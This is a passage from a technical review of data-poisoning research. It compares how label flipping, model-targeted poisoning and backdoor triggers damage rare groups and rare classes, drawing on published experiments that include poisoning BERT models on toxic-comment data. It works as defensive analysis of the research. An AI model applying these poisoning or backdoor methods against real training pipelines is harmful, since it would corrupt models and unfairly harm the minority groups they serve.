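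A model can also harm a rare group by treating it differently from others, even when overall accuracy is good. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies two groups of people and a classifier that gives each person a positive or negative decision, such as whether to offer them a job. The paper's first measure of unfairness, demographic parity, is the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions.

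The attacker in their model controls a random share η of the training examples and can replace them with anything. Let P be the smaller group's share of the population. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, for some sets of classifiers and some distributions, the attacker can with a probability of at least one half force any learner to accept both an accuracy loss and this much extra unfairness:

Extra gap ≥ η ÷ [2P(1 − P)(1 − η)], up to a maximum of 1

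In another theorem, the attacker forces a gap of at least η/(2P), again up to 1, while the learner still returns the most accurate classifier available, so the owner would see nothing wrong in the accuracy figures. The table gives both gaps in percentage points for an attacker who controls 1% of the data.

| Smaller group's share | Replaced examples per member of the group | Gap forced with a loss of accuracy | Gap forced with no loss of accuracy |
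|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 25.8 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The same budget forces a far larger gap when the group is rare. But the last column equals half the number of replaced examples per group member, up to its maximum, so the rare group's disadvantage disappears when that ratio is fixed.

The proof again uses two worlds that the attacker makes indistinguishable. They differ only on two unusual kinds of input, which together make up about η of the data, and the learner must choose between two classifiers, each right in one world. More training data does not help it choose. A wrong choice affects about the same number of people whatever the size of the smaller group, so it affects a larger fraction of that group when the group is small. The theorem cannot hold for every set of classifiers, because if a set includes a classifier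 that gives everybody the same decision, the learner can choose it and be perfectly fair by this measure despite any poisoning.

The second measure, equal opportunity, compares only people who deserve a positive decision. The relevant share is then the fraction of the population who both belong to the smaller group and deserve a positive decision. If the group is 10% of the population and a fifth of its members deserve one, that share is 2%.

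*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) gives a related bound for a fixed classifier. Corrupting a share η of the data can shift a group's apparent rate of positive decisions by at most η ÷ [(1 − η)P + η], where P is the group's share of the population. At η = 1%, that is about 2 percentage points for a group with half the population and 50 for a group with 1%, so corrupted data can make a fair classifier look very unfair to a small group.

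This can hurt everyone if the learner must treat the groups equally, because false data about a small group may force it to change its decisions about the large one. This is one way an attack on the tail could rank high in a comparison of overall accuracy. Blum and colleagues found that if the classifier can make some decisions at random, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to η under demographic parity and to √η under equal opportunity. Under equalised odds, which requires equal rates of both correct and mistaken positive decisions, even a small η forces a large loss on some distributions. Their guarantees cover accuracy, and fairness as measured on the corrupted data, so they do not rule out the real gaps that Konstantinov and Lampert describe.

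### Clean data that contradicts the attacker's model

Another way to measure resistance is to start from the model that the attacker wants and ask how much poison it would take to make training produce it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, derived a lower bound from the fact that training picks the model with the lowest total loss. Let f′ be the attacker's model and h any rival. On the clean data, f′ usually has a higher loss than h, and the poisoned examples have to make up the difference. If no single example can favour f′ over h by more than a certain amount, then:

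Poisoned examples needed ≥ (loss of f′ on the clean data − loss of h on the clean data) ÷ (largest amount by which one example can favour f′)

The full theorem adds terms for regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameter values) and uses whichever rival gives the highest bound. Rose and colleagues later measured the loss difference in the fraction's numerator for many groups.

Suppose the loss counts errors, so that one example can favour f′ by at most 1, and h makes no errors. If f′ is wrong only about a group of 100, the attacker needs at least 100 poisoned examples. If the classifier is instead a straight line, and every line that misclassifies the group also misclassifies 400 neighbouring examples, the attacker needs at least 500. Like the votes from similar groups discussed earlier, these neighbours raise the required ratio far more for a rare group than for a common one. They can even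 make a rare group harder to attack at a fixed budget than a larger group without such neighbours, since the bound for an isolated group of 300 is only 300.

If a model is flexible enough to get the group wrong without also getting its neighbours wrong, the bound falls back to the group's own size, as it does for a locally dependent learner. The bound also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, which is reasonable for simple models but not for neural networks.

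Suya and colleagues tested the bound on a linear classifier that predicts from census records whether a person has a high income. They divided the data into 20 clusters and chose three in which the classifier correctly classified every low-income person in the test set. Making it misclassify nearly all of them took between 1,866 and 2,163 poisoned examples for each cluster, and the lower bounds were 86% to 89% of these numbers. The training set had 15,682 examples, an average of 784 per cluster. Unless the three clusters were unusually large, the attacks used more than two poisoned examples for every clean one, well above the one-to-one ratio that would outvote a group on its own. Suya and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare groups by size.

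*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) analyzes the same problem using the gradient, the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters during training. Training can settle on a model only if these pushes cancel out. A model is therefore reachable if some set of poisoned examples exactly cancels the push of the clean data.

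For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, this leads to a simple threshold. Let t be an example's margin, which is positive if the attacker's model gets the example right, negative if it gets it wrong, and larger in size when the model is more confident. Each clean example pushes against the attacker's model by −t/(1 + eᵗ), so confident errors push hard against it and correct answers push slightly in its favour. However extreme a poisoned example is, it can push in the model's favour by at most about 0.28. The threshold is:

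Poisoned examples per clean example ≥ average push of the clean data against the model ÷ 0.28

If the average is negative, there is no minimum. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, there is never a minimum, because a single example can influence the model as much as the attacker likes.

A small group contributes almost nothing to this average. Suppose that every margin is 4 or −4 and the attacker's model is wrong only about a group with 0.1% of the data. The threshold is then zero. If the model must also get another 5% of the data wrong, the threshold rises to 0.47. For a training set of 100,000 with a target group of 100, that is about 47,000 poisoned examples.

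That figure applies to one exact model, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Dividing all the margins by four leaves every answer the same but brings the threshold back to zero. An attacker who cares only about the answers could aim for this less confident model, although reaching it with very little poison would take inputs far outside the normal range. Restricting inputs can reduce the damage. Lu and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model on MNIST with three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, compared with 11 when they kept the poisoned inputs within the range of the clean data.

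An attack can also do most of its damage with fewer poisoned examples than it needs to reach the intended model. In one of the census clusters, 1,258 poisoned examples cut accuracy to 0.7%, although the lower bound for reaching the intended model was about 1,831. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked the overall accuracy of a neural network on CIFAR-10. Their condition is necessary but not sufficient for such a network. They estimated that reaching the intended model, which was 22 points less accurate than the clean one, required at least 1.29 poisoned examples per clean example, but accuracy had already fallen by 14 points at a ratio of 0.03.

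## Experiments on groups of different sizes

The theory does not settle how much a rare group's neighbours protect it in real data. Three studies have measured the effects of poisoning on many groups. Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups in four datasets and reported which were harmed most. Rose and colleagues measured how much poison it took to make a linear classifier fail on each of thousands of groups. Gupta and colleagues attacked groups of 29 to 60,026 training examples at fixed poisoning ratios.

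### Annotated and clustered groups

Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into three parts: one for training the model, one for the attacker and one for testing. To attack a group, they took members of that group from the attacker's part, gave them all the same false label and added them to the training set. The number they added was a fixed multiple of the group's size, so any comparison between their groups is a fixed-ratio one.

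Some groups consisted of examples with the same annotations, such as race and age in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Others were clusters of examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. The models had to recognise objects in CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), gender in UTKFace, the sentiment of film reviews from the IMDB website, and incomes above $50,000 in UCI Adult, a set of US census records. The table gives the average target damage, in percentage points, for the five most damaged groups in each experiment.

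| Data | Groups | Layers trained | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | annotated | last only | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| UCI Adult | annotated | all (small network) | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| UTKFace | clustered | all | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | clustered | all | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | clustered | all | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | clustered with a different network | all | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

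The real networks showed some damage at α = 0.5 and did not fail completely at α = 2, whereas a locally dependent learner trained on clean, consistent labels would show no damage at 0.5 and fail completely at 2. On CIFAR-10, damage roughly doubled between 0.5 and 1 and then levelled off, as it might with a less sharp threshold, but on the film reviews it was still rising at 2. Collateral damage was typically about 1.5 points or less, but reached 2.9 in the UTKFace experiment with clustered groups.

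The last two rows differ only in how the groups were formed. Both attacks targeted a VGG-16 network, but in the last row Jagielski and colleagues clustered the images with a different network, ResNet-50, to test whether an attacker needs to know the victim's architecture. Damage at α = 1 fell from 62 points to 16. The groups averaged 181 and 119 training images, so size is an unlikely explanation for a gap this wide. A better explanation is that poisoning can more easily change a network's answers for a whole group when the network already represents the members as similar. Clustering a smaller network's training images by raw pixels, which doesn't reflect what the network has learned, also gave weaker attacks (19 points) than clustering by its deepest layer (33 points).

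It is also odd that quadrupling the poison made no difference in the last row. Some of those 16 points may therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs, which always looks like damage in the groups that happen to do worst.

Another experiment kept both the number of targets and the amount of poison fixed. Jagielski and colleagues used an existing attack, Witches' Brew, with 500 poisoned images against each set of 30 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded on an average of 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class. In this experiment, the attack worked better on targets that the network represented similarly.

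Changing the number of clusters made little difference to the damage. More clusters mean smaller groups, so this suggests size alone did not matter much at a fixed ratio. This evidence is weak because the reported results cover only the most damaged clusters. Small clusters have few test images, so their scores vary more by chance, and the worst few will look bad even if poisoning does little damage to the typical small cluster.

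For the same reason, the sizes of the worst-hit clusters are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the ten worst-hit clusters averaged 176 training images, while the average across all clusters was 250 (25,000 images split into 100 clusters). Smaller groups may be somewhat more fragile at a fixed ratio, or a few very large clusters may have pulled up the overall average while the worst-hit ones were of ordinary size.

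### The demographic cases

Jagielski and colleagues also present some of the attacks on annotated groups as a fairness problem. In the census data, accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. In UTKFace, the easiest group to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%.

The fall to 60% was probably measured on only a few photographs. Jagielski and colleagues don't say how many, but *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports 1,692 images of all ages in the dataset's "Others" category, which includes the Latino and Middle Eastern faces. About 30% of the images went into the test set, so it held at most around 500 from this category, and only a fraction of those would show people over 60. The highest damage to any annotated group in UTKFace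 was exactly 0.400 at all three poisoning ratios, a figure that two wrong answers out of five or four out of ten would give.

If the group had five test images, the 95% confidence interval for the poisoned model's error rate on it would run from 5% to 85%. With ten, it would run from 12% to 74%. The perfect score before the attack is also weak evidence, because a model with this one's overall accuracy of 84.6% would get all five images right about 43% of the time. *DBFed* (2023), a paper on reducing racial bias in predicting age from faces, left the "Others" category out of its UTKFace experiments because the category was small, badly labelled and had a large random effect on the results.

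White people aged 30 to 45, whom Jagielski and colleagues offer as a contrast, lost 15.2 points. If that figure comes from the same model at α = 2, this much more common group was also among the five that lost the most, since the other four in the worst five averaged 14 points. The comparison is therefore between one tiny group with an unreliable score and one large group that also did badly, so it is very weak evidence about rare groups in general.

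The census results are also noisy. Damage to the worst-hit annotated group was 31 points at α = 0.5, 47 at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2, although doubling the poison should not reduce the damage. The experiment also left out groups with more than 100 examples, so its rare groups can't be compared with common ones.

### How much poison a group needs

Rose and colleagues instead fixed the damage at half of a group being misclassified. They define the difficulty of the attack as the smallest amount of poison that causes this damage, as a share of the whole clean training set.

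They attacked a linear support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier. They used the attack by Suya and colleagues described above, which steers training towards a chosen target model and is stronger than flipping labels at random. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends heavily on the target model. In one example, making the classifier fail on half of a group took 87 poisoned examples with a well-chosen target and 647 with a poor one. They therefore tried many targets for each group and kept the successful attack that needed the fewest poisoned examples.

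They began with 1,430 artificial datasets of points in a plane, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. In 9,591 of the resulting groups, the clean model already got at least half the members wrong, so no attack was needed, which left 12,317 groups.

In datasets where the linear classifier was already inaccurate, almost every group was easy to attack. The hardest group they illustrate from such a dataset needed 70 poisoned examples for 2,000 clean ones, a difficulty of 0.035. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the illustrated difficulties ranged from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36. A group's position explains much of this spread. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an interactive article by the same researchers, shows one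 group at the edge of its class that was easy to attack and another in the middle that needed over 800 poisoned examples, because any line that misclassified it would also misclassify many of the points around it.

The researchers then formed groups in the UCI Adult census data from every combination of up to three features, such as occupation, sex and relationship status, and kept only the people with low incomes. Of 4,338 groups, 2,736 needed at least one poisoned example.

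For both kinds of data, Rose and colleagues compared the difficulty of each attack with four properties of the group: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and the model loss difference. To compute the loss difference, they searched for models that misclassified at least half of the group, took the lowest loss any of them had on the clean training data, and subtracted the clean model's loss on the same data. The difference is small when a classifier can misclassify the group without changing most of its other predictions. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. Group size did not correlate significantly with difficulty in either experiment.

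The loss difference unsurprisingly predicted difficulty, since it appears in the numerator of Suya and colleagues' lower bound and the attack comes from the same work. It isn't useful as a quick check because calculating it requires training several candidate models for every group. It is more informative that group size did not predict difficulty. A group's own members contribute to the loss difference, so larger groups should be harder to attack if all else is equal. Other differences between the groups were evidently large enough to hide this effect.

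Two groups of female clerical workers were similar in size but differed in how hard they were to poison. Women whose relationship status was "not in family" made up 1.3% of the training set, and those listed as "unmarried" made up 1.1%. The clean model classified everyone in both groups correctly. The difficulties were 0.07 and 0.02, respectively. With 15,682 training examples, that is about 1,100 poisoned examples for the first group, which had roughly 200 people, and about 310 for the second, which had roughly 170. The poisoning ratios were therefore around 5 and 2. A learner that treated each group separately would have changed its predictions at a ratio just above 1 in both cases, so neighbouring groups made both groups considerably harder to poison, and the first much more so than the second.

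A group's protection depends partly on who else shares its features. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified entirely correctly, the attack tended to be easier when a larger share of all the people with those features had high incomes. The correct label for these high earners is the false label that the attacker wants for the rest. But difficulty varied widely even among groups where the high-income share was between 20% and 30%, and Rose and colleagues found no simple description of a group that predicted difficulty in general.

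If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs really is unrelated to group size, as their result suggests, then rare groups are harder to attack at a fixed ratio of poisoned examples to group members. Suppose that two groups, with 50 and 500 members, both need 300 poisoned examples. They are equally hard to attack in a fixed-budget comparison, but the ratios are 6 and 0.6, so the smaller group can withstand ten times as many poisoned examples per member.

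The relation may not be quite so flat. In the census data, attacking all the low-income people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples, while attacking the much narrower group of divorced craft and repair workers took 281. Rose and colleagues required only that a census group appear in both the training and the test data, and they stopped each attack when the model misclassified half of the group's test members. For the rarest groups, the measured difficulty may therefore depend on one or two people, and such noise can hide a correlation. The groups also overlap heavily, so the 2,736 groups provide less evidence than the same number of separate groups would. Rose and colleagues also left out the groups that the clean model already failed on, more than a third of the total in the census data, which may have removed more rare groups than common ones.

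### Damage at a fixed ratio

Gupta and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of small and large groups at the same α. They ran 1,626 experiments on three datasets, flipping existing labels instead of adding examples. On UCI Adult, they attacked 63 groups defined by ethnicity, gender and education. On CivilComments, the models had to recognise toxic internet comments, and each of the 32 groups combined a topic, such as a religion, with whether the comment was toxic. On CelebA, the models had to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, and the nine groups were defined by hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and build.

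In CivilComments and CelebA, the attacks did almost nothing to groups below a certain size, but above it, damage rose steeply with group size. The smallest groups lost 4 points on average in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, even at higher poisoning ratios, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small groups of this kind appears to be infeasible. By contrast, at α = 2, a group of 314 comments lost 48 points on average across the models, and a group of 5,541 lost 79.

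In this design, the number of flipped labels grows with the size of the group. CelebA has 162,770 training images, of which 60,026 belong to the largest group. At α = 2, the attacker flips about 40,000 labels for that group, or a quarter of the training set. For the smallest group, with 226 images, the attacker flips about 151, less than 0.1% of the training set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on large groups are powerful because they make up a substantial part of the data. A model trained on 40,000 false labels has far less correct data nearby to draw on than a model trained on 151.

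Some of the resistance of the smallest CivilComments groups may be an artefact. The five smallest groups in the experiment, with 29 to 126 comments each, contain only toxic comments, while the eight largest contain only non-toxic ones. Non-toxic comments are much more common in the data, so even an unpoisoned model may miss many toxic comments about a rare topic. Target damage cannot exceed the clean model's accuracy, so if that model recognises only 10% of the toxic comments about Hinduism, an attack can lower its accuracy on them by at most 10 points. CelebA's groups don't have this problem, because gender is not part of their definition, and its small groups were also resistant, though there are very few of them.

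The smallest groups also have tiny test sets. CivilComments has about half as many test comments as training comments, so a group with 29 training comments would have around 14 test comments, and each changed answer would move the result by about 7 points. An average of 4 points over several such groups is still good evidence that the damage was not large, but it is not enough to rank the groups.

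The researchers may not have repeated any training runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Their total of 1,626 runs equals one run for each combination of group, model and ratio, assuming they used six models on the census data and counted the runs without poison.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, "particularly in cases involving underrepresented subpopulations". If this means that rare groups suffer more than common ones at the same ratio, their own figures suggest the opposite. A narrower reading is easier to defend, because the choice of model mattered most for groups about the size of the 314-comment group, which makes up only 0.12% of the training data and is rare by most standards.

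### Model size

The group of 314, which consists of non-toxic comments about Buddhism, lost 48 points on average, but the loss varied widely among the four language models. BERT Tiny, the smallest, lost 2 points, while BERT Medium lost 82. With about 156 test comments, chance in the choice of test data could account for only a few points of that gap.

Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering in most medium-sized CivilComments groups, though less clearly in CelebA. Model size hardly mattered for the smallest and largest groups. Poisoning did little damage to the smallest groups in any model, and for the largest groups at α = 2, the models' average damage differed by only 2 points in CivilComments and 1 in CelebA. Groups therefore seem to become vulnerable at a smaller size in larger models, which fits the idea that a model needs spare capacity to treat a group differently from its neighbours.

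Averaged over all groups at α = 2, damage in the largest model was 89% higher than in the smallest on UCI Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. At α = 1, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero, respectively. But the pattern did not hold for every group. On CivilComments at α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups and at least as accurate on the other 11.

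Model size did not affect all groups of similar size equally. For a group with 3% of the training data, damage in the largest model reached about 80 points on the census data, but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Even above the threshold, larger groups were not always damaged more. The group of 5,541 is only 2% of the data, but it lost 79 points, more than twice as many as the 3% group in CivilComments. Gupta and colleagues suggest that damage also depends on how easily a model can detect the features that define a group. In the census data those features are part of the input, whereas in CelebA the model has to infer them from pixels.

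Jagielski and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2021. Label flipping at α = 1 lowered accuracy on ten selected groups by an average of 8 points when they trained only the last layer of VGG-16 on UTKFace, which means adjusting about 8,000 numbers, and by 24 points when they trained all 134 million. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's evidence that a network memorises much less when most of its layers stay fixed.

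But the last-layer model was vulnerable to a stronger attack. When Jagielski and colleagues used a slower method that also adjusts the poisoned images, damage to its groups rose from 8 points to 39, which is more than label flipping did to the fully trained network. They could not run that method on the larger network because each attack would have taken more than a day, and a faster approximation was slightly less effective there than plain label flipping. The experiments therefore show that larger models are more vulnerable to simple label flipping, but not that they are more vulnerable to the strongest attack available against each model.

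### One result under three comparisons

Gupta and colleagues report both sizes and ratios, so we can calculate how many labels they flipped and compare the groups in other ways. For a group of n examples, they flip αn/(1 + α) labels. The table compares the group of 314 with the group of 5,541 comments about other religions. Both groups contain only non-toxic comments, so the imbalance between toxic and non-toxic groups does not affect the comparison. The overall accuracy figures assume no collateral damage and that each group makes up the same share of the test data as of the training data.

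| | Group of 314 | Group of 5,541 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped at α = 2 | 209 | 3,694 |
| Target damage | 48 points | 79 points |
| Target damage per 100 flips | 23 points | 2 points |
| Overall accuracy lost | 0.06 points | 1.6 points |
| Overall accuracy lost per 1,000 flips | 0.27 points | 0.44 points |

At a fixed ratio of flipped labels, the larger group loses more accuracy. Per flipped label, however, the smaller group loses about 11 times as many points of accuracy. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy does better by targeting the larger group, even allowing for the number of flips, because each flipped label there causes the model to get more answers wrong.

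The figure of 11 assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of flips, and it was not measured at a fixed budget. The first few hundred flips in a large group might cause none of the damage or most of it. Measuring the effect of 209 flips on the group of 5,541 would settle the matter, but nobody has reported that result. For the larger group to suffer as much as the smaller one at this budget, those 209 flips would have to cause 48 points of damage while 96% of the group's labels stayed correct. That would be 61% of the damage from under 6% of the flips. This seems unlikely, but Gupta and colleagues tested no ratio between 0 and 1, and this one would be about 0.04.

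The reverse comparison is also impossible, because an attacker cannot flip 3,694 labels in a group that has only 314. An attacker could instead add 3,694 poisoned examples to the small group, which might well overwhelm it.

The advantage of attacking the smaller group also depends on the model. BERT Tiny lost only 2 points on the group of 314 after 209 flips, and could quite possibly have lost as many on the larger group after the same number of flips. This seems much less likely for BERT Medium, which lost 82 points on the smaller group.

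### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are lined up.

| | Jagielski and colleagues | Rose and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held equal | poisoning ratio | damage (half the group) | poisoning ratio |
| Measured | damage | number of poisoned examples | damage |
| Poison | added, mostly by label flipping | added, with optimised inputs | existing labels flipped |
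| Models | neural networks | linear classifier | mostly neural networks |
| Groups reported | the most damaged | all that needed poison | all above a minimum size |
| Finding on size | no direct test | no significant correlation | larger groups suffered more |

Rose and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed to attack a group did not depend much on the group's size, which implies that small groups require a higher ratio of poison to group size. Gupta and colleagues found that small groups were harmed less at the same ratio, which is close to the same finding. Jagielski and colleagues' results neither support nor contradict it, because a list of the worst-hit groups does not show how the other small groups fared.

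The results for fixed budgets still conflict. The linear classifier gave rare groups no clear disadvantage, whereas the recalculated CivilComments result suggests a large one for neural networks. The type of model could explain this. The amount of poisoned data needed to attack a linear classifier depends mainly on the group's surroundings, but for a larger network, which can bend its boundary around the group, the number of correct labels inside the group matters more. BERT Tiny, whose results barely changed, behaved more like the linear classifier in this respect. Rose and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more complex models, though they think similar patterns could appear if a network's internal features preserve the spatial relationships between groups.

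The other differences between the studies probably matter less, but nobody has measured their effects separately. Flipping labels takes fewer changes to reach a given ratio than adding examples does. An optimised attack also needs less poison than random label flipping, and the size of this reduction could differ between small and large groups.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the group-size comparison on larger models. The closest follow-up is *(A)iSpy* (2026), which examines an attacker who has already compromised the system that trains a model. In its group experiments, the attacker flips the labels of one cluster during the last two passes through the training data. Between 95% and 100% of the cluster's examples then received the label the attacker wanted, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These rates are much higher than in the earlier studies, but the attacker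 also had far more control over training. *(A)iSpy* reports the rates by dataset and network, not by group size.

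## Experiments on rare classes in unbalanced datasets

A rare class differs from a rare group inside a common class because its neighbours have other labels. White doves help protect the correct label of brown doves because both are labelled "dove". Trucks that sound like cars are instead surrounded by cars, and "car" may be the label an attacker wants the model to give the trucks.

An unbalanced dataset biases a classifier against rare classes even without poison. Suppose a model cannot tell the sounds of 100 trucks from those of 60 cars. It makes the fewest training errors by calling them all trucks. If an attacker relabels f trucks as cars, there are 100 − f truck labels and 60 + f car labels, so the model switches to calling them all cars once f is greater than 20. Without the cars, f would have to be greater than 50. With 110 cars instead of 60, the model would call all of these trucks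 cars even without an attack.

Relabelling rare examples as common ones reinforces a model's bias toward common classes, while relabelling common examples as rare ones has to overcome it. The bias also makes an attack's effect harder to measure, because a model's ordinary mistakes on a rare class can look like the results of a successful attack.

An experiment on labelling errors, with no attacker, isolates the effect of class frequency most clearly. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) used two tasks with two classes each, one of which was telling cats from dogs. The researchers simulated labelling errors and built smaller datasets of equal size but different class balance. The errors did more damage the more unbalanced the classes were.

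Part of the reason may be that the same error rate makes a rare label much less reliable than a common one. If 10% of the labels are wrong in a set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 90 cats are labelled "dog" and 10 dogs are labelled "cat". Half of the 180 images labelled "dog" then show cats, but only about 1% of those labelled "cat" show dogs. An attacker would choose which labels to change, so the result is better evidence about careless labelling than about poisoning.

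### Backdoors under class imbalance

Besides its work on detection, *RPP* reports experiments on how class imbalance affects backdoor attacks. The researchers started with balanced datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits, and removed training images to make some classes rare. In one version, class sizes decreased gradually from one class to the next. In the other, one class kept all its images and the researchers cut the other nine to the same smaller size. The largest class was 2, 10, 100 or 200 times the size of the smallest. The test sets stayed balanced.

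The attack stamped a trigger, such as a small chessboard pattern, on randomly chosen images from the nine rare classes and relabelled them as the common class, the digit 0. It therefore always pushed the model in the direction of its bias.

The table gives the attack success rate on MNIST when 0.3% of the training set was poisoned. Trigger size measures how much the trigger changes the image. The first three rows are calculated from the design, assuming each digit has 6,000 images in the original dataset.

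| | Balanced | 2:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in each rare class | 6,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| Poisoned images | 180 | 99 | 34 | 20 | 19 |
| Share of rare-class images poisoned | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Success, trigger size 0.8 | 14% | 15% | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| Success, trigger size 4 | 39% | 48% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, trigger size 6 | 52% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
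| Success, trigger size 8 | 91% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Attack success rose with imbalance even though the number of poisoned images fell by about 90%. *RPP* reports that success also rose when the number of poisoned images stayed the same. An attacker who can poison only a limited number of images would therefore do better against the unbalanced dataset.

However, neither experiment keeps the poisoned share of the rare classes constant. Removing clean images shrinks the rare classes more than the training set as a whole, so poisoning 0.3% of the total affects a much larger share of those classes. This share is about 20 times higher at 200:1 than in the balanced data. With a fixed number of poisoned images, it would be 200 times higher. Attack success with the size-4 trigger also rises most sharply between 10:1 and 100:1, where this share increases most. The experiments do not show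 whether imbalance would still help the attacker if the share stayed constant.

The model's ordinary mistakes are another possible explanation. A model trained on only 30 images of each rare digit may misclassify some of those digits as 0 without any trigger, and the success rate counts these mistakes too. The weakest trigger's 36% success rate at 200:1 is a rough ceiling for this effect, so ordinary mistakes probably explain no more than 36 of the size-6 trigger's 100 points. The other 64 points are still more than the 52 that trigger reached on balanced data, so the backdoor itself seems to have become stronger.

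The evidence from weaker triggers is less convincing. With nine kinds of attack that used triggers smaller than 0.8, success was 6 to 23 points higher at 200:1 than on balanced data. Ordinary mistakes could explain increases this large.

On CIFAR-10, the same 0.3% poisoning rate succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at every level of imbalance, leaving almost no room for an increase. The researchers then tested the role of bias more directly with logit adjustment, a training method that compensates for differences in class frequency. It lowered the attack's success from 99.7% to 94.3% at 200:1 and made almost no difference at 2:1. Bias towards the common class may help such an attack, but the attack still mostly succeeds when that bias is reduced.

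### The sources for the claim about minority classes

*RPP* cites two papers for its statement that minority classes are particularly susceptible to poisoning. One, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) by Hongyi Wang and colleagues, is about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. Its attacks target unusual inputs, which may belong to common classes, so the paper does not test the effect of class frequency.

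*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that imbalance makes rare classes harder to attack. An attacker who picks images at random will pick few from the rare classes, so few training examples of those classes will contain the trigger.

Pang and colleagues also kept class frequencies fixed, with an imbalance of 50:1 in CIFAR-10 and 10:1 in CIFAR-100, and compared the classes within each dataset. Their attacker controls the whole training process, which gives it much more power than planting data would.

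The table gives their success rates on the unbalanced CIFAR-10. "Common" and "rare" refer to the largest and smallest thirds of the classes. The bias correction is again logit adjustment.

| Attack | Common images to common target | Rare images to common target | Rare images to common target, bias corrected | All images to rare target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 94% | 92% | 64% | 94% |
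| WaNet | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| D²AO (the paper's own) | 97% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Label-consistent | 80% | 89% | 82% | 34% |
| SIG | 90% | 92% | 90% | 41% |

The input-aware and WaNet attacks poisoned a random 10% of the training images, so on average they poisoned the same proportion of every class. For those attacks, the first two columns therefore compare rare and common images at the same poisoning rate, and the results differ little. This is probably because all the poisoned images teach the model the same association between trigger and target, so a rare class does not need many poisoned images of its own if the model has already learned the association from other classes. Label flipping without a trigger gives the model no such shared association to learn.

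Correcting the bias reduced success on rare images for all five attacks, by 28 points for the input-aware attack but by less than one for D²AO. On CIFAR-100, where the imbalance was milder, the correction changed success on rare images by about two points or less, and slightly increased it for one attack. How much an attack relies on the model's bias therefore seems to depend on both the attack and the imbalance.

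The last column shows a case in which rarity makes a class harder to use as an attack's target. The label-consistent and SIG attacks are clean-label attacks, meaning that the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in the target class and does not change their labels. Pang and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, which is 2,500 images in a class of 5,000 but only 50 in a class of 100. The attacks succeeded less than half as often with the rare target as with a common one. Attacks that change labels can take images from any class, so a small target class does not limit how many images they can poison. WaNet even did slightly better with a rare target, perhaps because poisoned images then made up most of the target class.

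*Wicked Oddities* (2024) found a similar but less regular pattern when it used SIG triggers at a 10% poisoning rate against four target classes. Success was 48% for a target class of 1,500 images and 44% for one of 900, but only 2% for one of 300 and 16% for one of 150. Since success was lower for the class of 300 than for the class of 150, something other than size must also have mattered. Choosing which images to poison, instead of picking them at random, raised success for the class of 300 to 24%.

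### A study of truck recordings

The most dramatic result for a rare class comes from *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), which trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from sound. Of the roughly 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Averaged over three training runs, the poisoned model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

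The attack left about 134 correctly labelled trucks, so the poisoning ratio was only about 0.36. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a ratio of 2 barely harmed the smallest groups. If the result is right, a rare class can be far more vulnerable to poisoning than a rare group inside a common class.

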